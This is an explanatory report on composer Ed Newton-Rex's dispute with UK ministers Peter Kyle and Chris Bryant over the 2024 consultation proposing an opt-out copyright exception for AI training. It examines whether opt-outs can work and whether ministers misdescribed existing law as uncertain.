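# Ed Newton-Rex's disputes with UK ministers Peter Kyle and Chris Bryant over AI and copyright

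## What did the government propose, and who were the people in the dispute?

In December 2024 the UK's Labour government proposed changing copyright law to let companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on copyrighted work unless the owner had objected. Peter Kyle, who ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and Chris Bryant, a minister both there and in the culture department, presented the plan to Parliament and the public. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had spent more than a decade making AI music software, opposed it. He disagreed with the ministers about whether creators could really opt out of training and whether the existing law was as uncertain as they said. The government has since moved away from the proposal, according to *What now for creatives, rightsholders and AI businesses in the UK*, a guide from the legal publisher Chambers.

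### Training and permission

A generative AI model is software that produces text, images, music or video on request. To build one, a developer gathers a very large number of existing works and runs them through a training program, which adjusts the model until it has picked up their patterns. An image model, for example, may learn from billions of pictures paired with descriptive keywords, according to the government's consultation paper, *Copyright and AI* (Intellectual Property Office, 2024). Training usually involves copying these works. Because copyright owners can authorise or forbid copying, the developer needs permission, normally a licence, unless the law makes an exception. One existing exception allows reasonable quotation. The dispute concerned a much larger one, a text and data mining (TDM) exception, which lets people copy protected works for computer analysis without asking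 the owner.

Some developers buy licences, but the Intellectual Property Office acknowledged that many models are trained on works from the open internet that nobody has expressly licensed for that use. It also acknowledged that the creators are not paid and often cannot find out whether their work is in a dataset. UK copyright law applies only to copying done in the UK, and the government said that leading developers were training their models abroad. Bringing that training to Britain was a large part of its case for reform.

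### The consultation and its four options

The consultation ran for ten weeks, from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The government said it would judge any reform by three objectives. Rights holders should control the use of their work and be able to charge for it; AI developers should have easy and lawful access to large volumes of material; and there should be more transparency about what went into the models. It then described four options:

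- Option 0 was to leave the law alone.
- Option 1 was to require an express licence for all training on copyright works, and to stop firms that served the UK from escaping the rule by training elsewhere. This was an opt-in system.
- Option 2 was a broad TDM exception, open to commercial users, with few or no restrictions and no need for permission. The government gave Singapore as an example of a country with an exception of this kind.
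- Option 3 was a TDM exception with an opt-out, which the paper called "rights reservation", together with transparency measures.

The government preferred Option 3, a copyright exception that would let companies copy any work to which they had lawful access, even for commercial purposes. This included anything openly available online or behind a subscription the company had paid for. If the rights holder had reserved their rights in a recognised way, the exception would not apply, and copying the work without a licence would be infringement. The government proposed that owners of online works should reserve their rights in a machine-readable form, meaning a signal that data-collecting software could detect automatically. Developers would also have to disclose more about the sources of their training material.

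The model for this proposal was Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which contained a similar exception. The government regarded it as a useful precedent but conceded that the EU opt-out had not worked consistently in practice and that nobody could yet say how far it had led to more licensing.

The government preferred Option 3 largely because it saw problems with the alternatives. Doing nothing would leave both sides in a legal position that the government considered unclear. Compulsory licensing would give creators more control, but the government said it would make Britain "significantly less competitive" than the EU and the US, and some of the most capable models might never reach British users. It added that licensing might not increase, since developers could go elsewhere. The broad exception in Option 2 would give developers their material, but rights holders would lose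 both control and payment, and it might be hard to reconcile with Britain's treaty obligations. Only Option 3 seemed to the government capable of meeting all three objectives, and it called that option "the primary object of this consultation".

The government said it would not introduce its preferred exception without effective measures for transparency and for reserving rights. It admitted that the existing tools for opting out had significant technical limitations, so the proposal depended on improving them.

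### Ed Newton-Rex

Newton-Rex is a composer who has worked in the AI industry. Boosey & Hawkes and Novello publish his music, which includes choral works. In 2010 he founded Jukedeck, one of the first companies to generate music with AI. According to King's College London's *Ed Newton-Rex*, a biographical page, he led the AI music lab at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, after it bought Jukedeck, and then led product for TikTok in Europe. He later became vice-president of audio at Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. His team there built Stable Audio, a music generator trained on licensed recordings, with a share of the revenue going to the rights holders.

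Newton-Rex resigned in November 2023, after Stability AI told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted material was "fair use", an American doctrine that permits some copying without permission or payment. He gave a legal objection and a moral one in his public resignation letter, *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*. Fair use depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the original work, and he pointed out that generative models can produce work that competes with the material they were trained on. He also thought it wrong, whatever the law, for companies worth billions of dollars to take creators' work without permission and use it to make possible replacements for them. But he wrote, "I'm a supporter of generative AI," and Stable Audio was an example of the kind he could support.

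In 2024 Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies for fairer practices in obtaining training data. On 22 October he published the Statement on AI Training, a single sentence calling unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat" to creators' livelihoods that "must not be permitted". More than 10,000 creators had signed it by the time it appeared, according to TechRadar's *Kevin Bacon, Julianne Moore, Thom Yorke, and 10K+ creators sign warning*. The total later passed 50,000. He also organised *Is This What We Want?*, a protest album that 1,000 UK musicians co-wrote.

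Newton-Rex opposed the British plan before the consultation began. When reports first suggested that the government favoured an opt-out, he was already arguing in *Generative AI opt-outs are unfair and unworkable* that such schemes gave rights holders only an illusion of control. He wanted opt-in consent, which was close to Option 1 of the government's four options.

### Peter Kyle and Chris Bryant

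Kyle became Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology on 5 July 2024, immediately after Labour won the general election. The consultation paper went to Parliament in his name. Bryant became a minister of state, the rank below the cabinet, three days after Kyle's appointment. He served in both Kyle's department (DSIT) and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. He was responsible for the creative industries at the culture department and for data protection, telecoms and digital infrastructure at DSIT, as Travel Weekly's *Sir Chris Bryant confirmed as new minister for tourism* reported. Feryal Clark was the minister responsible for AI, but Bryant spoke for the copyright plan in the Commons, where he described it as a joint effort between himself and Clark, their departments and the Intellectual Property Office.

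Both ministers changed jobs before the policy was settled. Kyle became Secretary of State for Business and Trade on 5 September 2025, according to the UK government's *The Rt Hon Peter Kyle MP*. Bryant left both his departments the next day and joined Kyle's new department as a minister of state. Both held those jobs until 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Bryant became Northern Ireland Secretary that day, according to the UK government's *The Rt Hon Sir Chris Bryant MP*.

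Kyle first commented publicly on the plan in a brief statement for the UK government's press release *UK consults on proposals to give creative industries and AI developers clarity*. He said that the existing framework was failing to help either the creative industries or the AI sector compete globally. He offered "a balanced package of proposals" to deal with uncertainty about the law, and spoke of partnership between the two sectors. He did not mention the exception or the opt-out, but the rest of the press release explained both and repeated the promise that the government would introduce no exception without working measures for transparency and rights reservation.

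Bryant went into much more detail. He launched the consultation in a written statement on 17 December (Bryant, 2024), then spoke in the Commons and took questions from MPs the next day. According to the official record of that session in Parallel Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he presented three measures: transparency from developers about what they had trained on and how they had acquired it, a new system for reserving rights, and the TDM exception. He said these were "contingent upon each other" and that "the whole package will not work" without a simple technical means of reserving rights. He had tried the existing tools the weekend before, posing as various musicians and artists, and had found the process "phenomenally difficult and complicated". He believed that if the technical problem could be solved, there was "a potential win-win solution" in which developers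 would train in Britain with legal security and creators would gain new income from licences.

Bryant said in his speech that the exception would cover works whose owners had licensed them "or otherwise chosen not to reserve their rights". But under Option 3 it would also cover the work of a photographer who had never heard of the scheme and so had made no choice, which mattered a great deal to opponents.

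He also explained why the government was wary of requiring permission first. He argued that developers abroad would keep training on British material and might then be unable to offer the resulting models in the UK, which would hurt British businesses, including creative ones. He feared that if the law stayed as it was, companies in other countries would have scraped all UK content within two or three years.

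MPs questioned how open the consultation was. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, said the government had "already picked one side in this debate" and asked for the consultation to run longer than ten weeks because it had begun just before Christmas. Bryant refused the extension and denied having sided with anyone. Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, asked why there was no opt-in option. Option 1 was in effect an opt-in, since it would have required a licence in every case, but the government had argued against it in the consultation paper.

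### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Suspicion that ministers had already made up their minds grew on 13 January 2025, six weeks before the consultation closed. That day the UK government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Kyle had commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford soon after taking office. Alongside proposals on areas such as computing power, skills and public services, Clifford urged the government in Recommendation 24 to make the UK's rules on text and data mining "at least as competitive as the EU". He wrote that uncertainty over intellectual property had gone on too long, that the EU had found a way to support innovation while leaving rights holders in control, and that the UK was falling behind.

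Clifford recommended urgently resolving the existing position, which ruled out the consultation's Option 0. The government had already said that Option 1 would make Britain less competitive than the EU. That left Option 3, which resembled the EU's rule, or Option 2, which was even more permissive. Starmer said in his foreword to the official reply that he was happy to endorse Clifford's plan and "take the recommendations forward".

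Newton-Rex asked in the Guardian why anyone should answer a consultation whose outcome seemed already settled. Complete Music Update's *Copyright group says UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan stance on data mining* noted that the plan in effect called for an EU-style exception while ministers were "supposedly scrutinising that proposal", and reported that a copyright group found this "deeply concerning". In the Commons that day, John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP, raised Clifford's recommendation with Kyle and asked about the consultation. Starmer had said that morning that he wanted a clear and trusted copyright regime, and Whittingdale said many people in the creative industries thought they already had one.

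The documents give Newton-Rex's charge a good deal of support but don't prove it. The strongest evidence is the government's statement in the consultation paper that it would use the responses "to shape how we implement our proposed approach". This suggests that it had already chosen a direction and was consulting on how to carry it out. But the government also said in the paper that it had not settled on the precise form of its intervention, and its first two questions were whether respondents agreed with it about Option 3 and which option they preferred.

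The official reply to Clifford, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), is also more guarded than Starmer's foreword. It answers the recommendations one by one, and most of the answers begin with "Agree", but the answer to Recommendation 24 says only, "The government has launched a consultation." Elsewhere it promises to secure "a competitive copyright regime" that supports both sectors, but it does not commit to an exception. The government had kept its options open on paper, although a composer reading the prime minister's endorsement in January 2025 had reason to think the matter closed. The government eventually abandoned its preference for the opt-out.

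## Would an opt-out have given creators control over their work?

The government's plan depended on creators being able to keep their work out of AI training. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), a paper he wrote the month before the consultation opened, Newton-Rex argued that no existing or future scheme would let them do this.

### Copies outside the creator's control

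The most common way to opt out is with robots.txt, a short text file at the top level of a website. The site's owner uses it to list which crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) may visit and which pages they may read. A 2025 Tony Blair Institute report on AI and copyright noted that Newton-Rex's own file names several crawlers and bars them from every page. Compliance is voluntary, so a developer can ignore the file. But Newton-Rex's main objection would still apply even if the law made everyone obey it.

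A robots.txt file applies to a web address rather than to a work, and the same copyrighted work may appear at many addresses. A photographer can block crawlers from their own site but not from the site of a company that has used their picture in an advertisement. A newspaper can block crawlers, but its readers may post screenshots of its articles on social media. Newton-Rex called these downstream copies. A developer can still collect them with a crawler that obeys every robots.txt file.

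In December 2025, Newton-Rex used his own music to explain the problem with an opt-out to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). He writes choral pieces, and shops and websites sell the sheet music. A choir buys a piece, performs it, and sometimes records and broadcasts it. Nobody asks him before the broadcast. If the broadcaster then puts the recording on its website, Newton-Rex can block crawlers from his own site, but the broadcaster decides whether they can collect the recording. If it lets them, a developer can train a music model on his composition without breaching any opt-out.

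A notice refusing permission for AI training could instead be included in a file's metadata, which is information stored inside the file, such as a photographer's name. However, metadata is easily lost. Newton-Rex gave the example of X, which removes it from images when users upload them. The Association of Photographers made the same complaint about platforms in its evidence to the government, summarised in the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a shorter version of *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, Newton-Rex compared the method to leaving a bike unlocked with a note asking people not to steal it.

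He also wrote that there was no way to add metadata to text. That is true of a paragraph pasted into a web page, but not of an e-book, since at least one standard lets publishers put a training notice inside the file. For the choral piece, metadata would be useless even if every platform preserved it, because the choir's recording is a new file that never contained any notice the composer put in the score.

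Newton-Rex also considered a central directory of opted-out works. Developers would check their datasets against it using automatic content recognition, software that identifies a song or picture by its content rather than its label. He thought this would miss altered versions, lyrics within songs, dialogue within films, bootleg concert recordings and screenshots of text. To catch his choral piece, the software would have to recognise the composition in a performance he had never registered.

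His argument is weaker here, because content recognition does work for some material. The BPI, which represents British record labels, told the government that online platforms already use it widely to filter out infringing uploads, and that the developers of a music model, Stable Audio Open, had used it to remove copyrighted music from a dataset. Sebastian Posth, who helped create an international standard for identifying content, described a related method to MPs in February 2025 (Culture, Media and Sport Committee and Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Anyone with a file can run a standard algorithm on it to produce a short code, and similar files produce similar codes. The owner publishes the code with their wishes about training, and a developer can look these up even if the file has lost its metadata.

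That could help a photographer whose picture has spread online. It would probably do little for Newton-Rex, because a choral recording and a printed score have almost nothing in common as files. He overstated his case, at least for photographs and commercial recordings, when he called it impossible to opt out content itself, but none of these tools solves the choral example.

### Models that already exist

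Even an opt-out that covered every copy would come too late for models that developers had already trained. Newton-Rex pointed out that no scheme had forced companies to retrain their models from scratch without the opted-out works. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not open it to all developers until July 2023, so a writer who opted out between those dates could not have kept their work out of it. Once a developer has published an open model for download, nobody can recall it.

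Synthetic data, or AI-generated material, also limits the control an opt-out gives creators. A developer can train one model on human songs, use it to generate more songs, and train a second model on those. The second model learns indirectly from the human songs, although its dataset contains none of them. Newton-Rex called this "copyright laundering" and said no opt-out scheme had ever required developers to delete synthetic data.

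The Tony Blair Institute thought the delay mattered less than this suggests, because consumers rarely use old models. The model that first powered ChatGPT was unavailable within a couple of years. The institute wanted developers to check for opt-outs every time they used data in training, so that an objection would take effect with the next model. This is a reasonable answer for commercial chatbots, but it doesn't deal with open models or synthetic data. Repeated checks would also be expensive. OpenAI told the government that developers would face a legal review before each training run and an endless cycle of checking, removing and retraining.

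### Why so few people opt out

Newton-Rex told the Lords that another problem was, if anything, more important than downstream copies: most people who have the chance to opt out miss it. His 2024 paper and the shorter version contrasted low take-up with what creators said in polls:

- Cloudflare, a company that provides network and security services for websites, reported in July 2024 that 16% of the 100 most visited sites on its network blocked AI crawlers. The figure was 8.8% for the top 1,000 and about 3% for the top million.
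- In February 2024, over two-fifths of the 100 biggest news sites in English had not blocked a single AI crawler.
- AudioSparx, a music library, let its members opt out of a training deal for Stable Audio, which Stability AI launched in September 2023. Only 10% did so.
- In a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said AI companies must ask permission and 93% called for payment. In a poll of British visual artists, 94% wanted payment.

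Newton-Rex concluded that people did not realise they could opt out, or did not know how. He had some direct evidence for this. The news site 404 Media reported that when the online teaching platform Udemy gave its course creators a period to opt out, many heard about it only after it had ended.

But his figures compare different people making different choices. Cloudflare counted websites, and its busiest customers presumably include shops and software companies that have little creative work to protect and want AI search tools to find them. A site's operator decides whether to block crawlers, so the count doesn't show what the writers and photographers published there would choose. The polls came from organisations that collect royalties for creators. Their members may care more about copyright than other people who put work online, and those with strong views may have been more likely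 to answer.

The AudioSparx figure is even harder to compare with the polls, because Stability AI was offering a share of its revenue. A composer who thought AI companies should pay for music could happily stay in a scheme that paid. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society told the Communications and Digital Committee that 84% of the 1,000 artists her organisation surveyed would license their work if they were paid. The 10% who left the AudioSparx deal are therefore a poor guide to how many creators would opt out of the unpaid training the government proposed to allow.

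Indifference could also explain part of the gap. Telling a pollster that companies should ask permission takes a moment, but opting out a career's worth of work could take weeks, and some people who object in principle won't think it worth the effort. Newton-Rex listed reasons besides ignorance for not opting out, including the amount of work, fear of disappearing from search results and a preference for waiting to see what happened. He also cited a Cloudflare finding that 85.2% of customers who took any action on AI crawlers blocked them. That suggests informed people mostly refuse, although the people who object most are also the most likely to act.

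So the figures show that opting out was uncommon, but not why. Newton-Rex's objection to the policy still holds, because an AI company could not tell a creator who was content from one who had never heard of the scheme, and could train on the work of both. He accepted that opt-outs could be fair in some other areas, such as organ donation and pensions, if people had a clear chance to object or were not harmed by failing to. But he thought a creator who missed the chance to opt out of AI training would be helping to build a competitor.

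Some of his evidence is also out of date. According to the UK Government, Cloudflare launched a service in July 2025 that blocks AI crawlers by default from the sites it hosts, so the owners of those sites no longer need to know about robots.txt to be protected. Owners can also allow or refuse crawlers based on what the crawlers are for, which partly answers Newton-Rex's complaint that a publisher had to choose between refusing training and appearing in AI-powered search. The service doesn't help people whose work is on someone else's site.

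### Bryant's answer

On 23 April 2025 the Labour MP James Frith told Bryant that no technical solution for reserving rights yet existed. Bryant replied that Frith was "absolutely right", according to Hansard's *Intellectual Property* (2025), the official record of the debate. He added that robots.txt did not work for creators who advertised their work online and did not want to vanish from the internet. But he thought Britain would lead the world if it could deliver a solution in the next 12 to 18 months, and said he was "determined to make it happen".

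On 7 May, he said he wanted every copyright owner to be able to assert their rights across all platforms with very little effort, according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). He argued that people who could develop AI on their laptops should be able to build such a system, and promised a taskforce to encourage it. He suspected that if it succeeded, "opt-out will look remarkably like opt-in."

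A week later the Labour MP Alison Hume asked Bryant whether the opt-out was still the government's preferred approach, according to Hansard (2025). He answered that ministers had always been consulting on a package, and that they would not introduce it unless they were confident of a technical solution that made it simpler for creators to enforce their rights and led to more licensing. He added that he expected words, images and music to need different solutions.

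This is a better reply than Bryant's critics sometimes allowed. He had attached the condition when he launched the consultation, so the failings of robots.txt were a reason to delay the exception, not necessarily to abandon it. But he had no design to offer. According to Parallel Parliament, he had told MPs at the outset that the government would not write the technical solution and that the two sides would have to work it out. Newton-Rex's objection was that works end up in places their creators don't control. A simple button on every platform would not have helped him with a recording on a broadcaster's website, or protected people who never heard about the button.

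### The case for an opt-out

The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former Labour prime minister, gave the fullest outside defence of the government's proposal, calling it sound policy despite "significant implementation and enforcement challenges". Much of its case was that without an exception, developers would keep training on British work abroad, as Bryant also expected, so creators would be no better protected and Britain would lose the investment. The government could try to ban models trained abroad, but the institute thought a ban would be very hard to enforce, since people can run advanced models on a laptop, and would deprive the rest of the economy of useful tools.

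The institute also objected to treating all training as theft. It argued that people who read the news and then sell their general knowledge at work owe the newspaper nothing beyond the price of access. Newton-Rex's point about competition applies here, since no reader could produce rival work at the scale a model can.

The institute accepted that a robots.txt file was not enough to opt out downstream copies. It wanted the law to require developers to check whether the owner had opted a work out anywhere, not just at the address where they found it. The company Spawning already ran a registry where artists could tag copies of their work around the web, and developers could check it with one line of code. The institute expected that AI agents would soon be able to find the copies and keep such registries up to date.

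It did not promise complete control. It said that preventing people from copying a work is extremely difficult once the work is on the open internet, and that nobody has a right to an internet that perfectly suits their economic interests. Newton-Rex would agree with the first point but draw the opposite conclusion. Under an opt-in, a developer legally needs permission to use a work wherever it finds it, even if the copy is on someone else's site. An unscrupulous company could still take the work, but the creator would not have lost the right to object by failing to find that copy.

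Some of the technology industry also backed the plan. The UK Government reported that the IP Federation, which represents companies that rely on intellectual property, urged it to enact the plan "without delay". Some members of techUK, the sector's main trade body, saw the plan as the minimum needed to keep Britain competitive. Google supported a modified version and thought existing tools such as robots.txt could give rights holders choice and control.

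Smaller companies were less keen on an opt-out. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, which represents about 4,000 start-ups, told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the coalition preferred the broad exception in Option 2. Ali said the technology for an opt-out did not yet exist in the form start-ups needed, and warned about the cost of continually checking whether someone had changed their mind.

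### What officials found

By January 2026 officials had spent months discussing these problems with both industries. Ollie Ilott, the interim director general for AI at DSIT, told the Communications and Digital Committee that they had learned opting out was a burden, especially for creators working alone (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). Ilott added that if the government made it extremely easy, everyone might withdraw their work, and the exception would not give developers the material it was meant to provide. AI companies would face this drawback if the opt-out came to resemble an opt-in, as Bryant hoped.

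Ilott also gave an example of how hard it was to apply an opt-out to a particular piece of text. If he quoted a passage from a novel in a book review on a blog, nothing in the page's metadata would show which paragraph was his and which was the novelist's, so a developer would not know that the novelist's opt-out applied to the quoted passage. Newton-Rex had described the same difficulty with his choral music.

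Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the committee that there were challenges the government "had not anticipated or fully understood" before the consultation. She said it did not have a workable opt-out proposal, although the problems might be solvable.

The UK Government reached much the same view in its March 2026 report, when it also withdrew its preference for Option 3. It found that existing tools did not meet all rights holders' needs. Platforms stripped metadata, and creators often lacked the time or knowledge to use the tools. A registry could block works already in a dataset, even if their metadata had been removed, but it would need more infrastructure and would still depend on people adopting it.

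The government could not predict how many works would remain available under an opt-out. If owners withdrew many works, developers would still need licences to assemble a big enough dataset, and little might change. If opting out proved too difficult, the result would be close to Option 2, and creators trying to sell licences would compete with free material. The government did not rule out a workable system, and proposed to help industry develop good practice while leaving the tools mainly to the market. Nearly 11 months after Bryant spoke of a solution within 12 to 18 months, the government still had no system of the kind he had described.

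## Was UK copyright law on AI training uncertain, as ministers said?

Ministers also argued that reform was needed because nobody could be sure how copyright law applied to AI training. Newton-Rex replied that the law was clear and that the government had misled the people it was consulting.

### What ministers said in December 2024

Kyle presented his proposals in the government press release that launched the consultation as a way "to address uncertainty about how copyright law applies to AI". Ministers wrote in the foreword to the Intellectual Property Office paper that "this legal uncertainty" was undermining investment in AI. Bryant (2024) told MPs in a written statement that the application of copyright law to training was "disputed", and referred to this as "uncertainty".

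These statements ran together three claims:

- The law was disputed. AI companies and rights holders disagreed about what it allowed.
- The law was unclear. Even a good lawyer could not say with confidence which side was right.
- The law was hard to enforce. A photographer with a clear legal right might be unable to find out who had copied a picture, or to afford a court case.

The government had good evidence that the law was disputed and hard to enforce, but a law can be clear even when people dispute it, because one side may be wrong. Some developers argued that existing exceptions covered training in Britain, and those who trained elsewhere could argue that British law did not apply to them. Rights holders rejected both arguments. Many developers disclosed little about their sources, which made infringement difficult to prove.

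Whether the law is unclear or just hard to enforce affects what Parliament should do. A copyright exception is one way to clarify an unclear law. But if the law is already clear, creators need transparency and cheaper ways to bring a claim, and an exception would take away a right they already have.

### Section 29A

Newton-Rex argues that a developer needs permission to copy works for training unless an exception applies. The exception for text and data mining, which the government added to the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 in 2014 as section 29A, covers only non-commercial research. He concludes that a company needs a licence if it trains a model in order to sell access to it.

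The government accepted most of this in its own paper. It said in the executive summary that copying works to train a model required a licence unless an exception applied, and in paragraph 123 that section 29A covered non-commercial research. Victoria Collins made Newton-Rex's point in the Commons the day after the consultation opened. "There is no uncertainty in existing law," she told Bryant, according to StreetGuide's copy of the debate.

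However, besides section 29A, a developer could also try to use the Act's exception for some temporary copies that computers make as part of a technical process, such as those in a web browser's cache. The Intellectual Property Office reported that some people thought this exception covered AI training, but said it was "not clear if this would be the case". The EU introduced the rule in 2001, long before today's AI models existed.

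This is a gap in Newton-Rex's argument, though probably a small one. The exception applies only to copies that are transient or incidental and have no economic significance of their own. Newton-Rex told the Lords that Meta, Apple, Nvidia and other companies had used Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books. Copies that remain available for one company after another to download are hardly temporary. A developer that processed each work once and immediately deleted its copy would have a better case for the exception.

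*Permission to learn*, a paper by the think tank Onward, took the government's side, arguing that legal uncertainty in Britain pushed developers to train in countries such as the US, Japan and Singapore. The government had made a similar argument in its consultation paper, saying developers preferred places with "clearer or more permissive rules". But clearer rules and more permissive rules are different reasons for leaving, since a company may avoid Britain because it knows the law there is against it.

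The American example also counts against uncertainty as the main reason developers avoided training in Britain. Bryant told MPs in December that neither side could wait for litigation in Britain or the US to clarify the law. If developers were willing to train in the US while its courts were still deciding what fair use allowed, uncertainty alone would not have kept them out of Britain.

### How the ministers changed their account

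Over the next five months, Kyle and Bryant moved from calling the law uncertain to calling it clear. In his speech of 18 December, Bryant said the application of the law was "fiercely disputed" and that developers complained of "the legal uncertainty". On 12 February 2025 Kyle told MPs it was time "to give certainty" to both sectors, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). But in a letter of 21 March to the chairs of two Commons committees, Kyle and Nandy (2025) wrote of building on "our strong copyright framework" and did not mention uncertainty.

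On 23 April, Bryant openly dropped the argument that the law was uncertain. "I am not reiterating the line about whether or not there is legal certainty," he said, according to Hansard. Instead, he described individual creators who had told him they didn't know where they stood. They understood how Getty Images, a large picture agency, could go to court, but not how they could enforce their own rights over work they had posted online. Bryant said the system was robust but easier to use for people with "lawyers and cash". This argument was stronger than the one he had dropped, but it was about enforcement and gave no obvious reason for a new copyright exception.

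Bryant went further on 7 May, when speaking about the Data (Use and Access) Bill (the Data Bill), to which peers and MPs wanted to add copyright protections. According to Parallel Parliament, he said the existing exception was only for non-commercial research, which he thought was "absolutely clear in law" and needed no clarification. This was also the central point of Newton-Rex's legal argument.

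Bryant also assured MPs that if they supported the government that day, copyright law would remain "precisely as robust tomorrow as it is today", according to Parallel Parliament. He was answering people who thought the Data Bill itself would weaken copyright. The bill contained no opt-out or new exception, so he was right about its immediate effect. But the government was still considering the exception in its consultation, and Bryant did not promise that later legislation would leave copyright as strong.

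In the same debate, Bryant accused his critics of contradicting themselves by telling him the law was certain while asking him to change it: "Those two things cannot be true at the same time." But people can be certain what a law says and still want new measures to help enforce it. Complete Music Update (2025) reported that the amendments peers had passed in January would have made AI companies disclose how they used creative works, and would have applied British copyright law to every AI platform marketed in the UK. Neither change implied any doubt about the rule for training in Britain. Bryant's objection was stronger against another amendment, which by his account just told people to comply with the law.

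According to Parallel Parliament, Kyle said on 22 May, "Existing copyright law is very certain, but it is not fit for purpose." He was answering Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, who had complained that ministers kept repeating a "mantra" about uncertainty. Kyle said he had "not used the word 'uncertainty'" and had not implied that uncertainty was the problem.

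He had used the word in his quotation in the December press release. Perhaps he meant that he hadn't used it in the Commons, where in February he had spoken only of giving people "certainty". But he also denied implying it, and promising two industries certainty about the law implies that they lack it.

Ministers called the law uncertain in December and clear by May, though neither the law nor their basic statement of it had changed. On 7 May Bryant told MPs that people in the UK could use copyright material only with a licence or under an exception, as the government had said in the consultation paper.

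### The open letter

Eight days after Kyle's denial, Newton-Rex sent him an open letter, *UK government correction of misleading claims on AI & copyright* (openletter.earth, 2025). He quoted the press release and argued that there was "no uncertainty", because UK law already prohibited companies from training commercial generative AI on copyrighted work without a licence. He noted that ministers who had called the law uncertain, including Kyle, now said it was clear. He welcomed this but said it did not go far enough, because the government had never admitted that it had misled the public in the consultation document, "whether intentionally or not". He asked Kyle to publicly acknowledge and correct the error.

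By December 2025 the letter had 677 signatures, of which openletter.earth had verified 632. Neither Kyle nor DSIT appears to have replied publicly.

Newton-Rex was right about the ministers' change of position, and he had a reasonable case for a correction. The foreword described the law as uncertain but did not mention that its text and data mining exception excluded commercial use. The executive summary gave the general rule that training required a licence, alongside further complaints about a "lack of clarity". The government could have corrected the impression this gave in a few sentences, without accepting Newton-Rex's claim that there was no uncertainty at all, which overstated how settled the law was.

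### The nine statements

In evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 2 December 2025, Newton-Rex said the government had incorrectly told the Commons "in at least nine instances" that copyright law was uncertain about AI training (*AI and copyright*, 2025). He did not name Kyle or Bryant, or list the instances.

The parliamentary record clearly supports the charge that ministers repeatedly called the law uncertain, but the number of times depends on what counts. Bryant's written statement of 17 December is the plainest example. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) issued a statement with the same sentences, so a generous count might include that text twice. In his speech the next day, Bryant attributed the complaint of uncertainty to developers, but he also warned of what might happen "if there is no legal clarity in the UK".

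Other remarks are less direct. Bryant told the Labour MP Florence Eshalomi that "we need to provide legal certainty in this space", according to Parallel Parliament. He told John Whittingdale that he wanted AI developers to have "the legal certainty that they need". Kyle's remarks of 12 February were similar. The count of nine is plausible if every promise of certainty counts as a claim that the law was uncertain, but a count of outright assertions would be lower.

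Newton-Rex told the Lords that such statements "obviously" discouraged licensing, since a company has less reason to pay for training data if the government suggests it may not have to. He was "very confident" that some British AI companies had held off licensing for this reason, but did not name them. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society, who testified beside him, had more direct evidence. Her organisation had contacted almost every company that made image generators, and many replied, in her words, "let's just wait and see where the Government consultation will go".

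Those companies were waiting to see whether the law would change, which is different from doubting what the existing law meant. The preferred option probably harmed licensing more than any minister's use of the word "uncertainty" did. The law firm Lewis Silkin made a similar argument in *Unfinished works UK government kicks AI copyright reform down the road* (2026), saying that the government itself had been the main source of uncertainty over the previous year because it had proposed a reform that would weaken copyright. Respondents to the consultation had also complained that the proposals were hurting the market.

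Even so, the proposals were only one obstacle to licensing. Newton-Rex told the Lords that companies had copied one another's use of unlicensed data since the early language models, and that some investors refused to back firms that paid for data. He also said AI companies and rights holders had made at least 30 large deals before 2025.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Newton-Rex limited his claim to training in the UK, but many models used in Britain were trained abroad. UK copyright law does not cover that training, but it is much less clear whether a company infringes UK copyright by offering such a model to people in the UK. The Intellectual Property Office asked respondents whether the status of these models needed clarifying.

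This question reached the High Court when Getty Images sued Stability AI, Newton-Rex's former employer, for allegedly using Getty's photographs without permission to train Stable Diffusion. Stability AI responded to the training claim by saying it had trained the model outside the UK. As Newton-Rex had pointed out, it did not argue that the same training would have been legal in the UK.

Getty dropped its training claim during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in a journalists' union newsletter, also says the case failed partly because of jurisdiction. The court therefore never decided whether unlicensed commercial training in the UK was legal.

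Getty continued with its claim that the finished model, Stable Diffusion, was itself an infringing copy of its photographs. British law forbids importing or dealing in such copies, even if they were made abroad. The High Court rejected the claim in November 2025, finding that the model did not store or reproduce the photographs. A model consists of numerical values adjusted during training, and the court did not regard these as a copy of the pictures that had influenced them.

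A Munich court later took the opposite view of a music generator. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, had sued the American company Suno over six compositions. According to The Freelance, the court held that the model contained copies of songs because people could extract the originals from it. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of a recording's data but still holds the recording. The German ruling does not bind British judges, and one model may memorise more of its training material than another. But the disagreement shows that the legal status of a finished model was open to serious argument.

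Kyle's original phrase, "uncertainty about how copyright law applies to AI", covered this question. On that point, his December 2024 statement was more accurate than his later assurance that the law was "very certain". The government was more careful in its 2026 impact assessment. As Lewis Silkin noted, it said only that "some aspects" of the law and its application to AI training were disputed.

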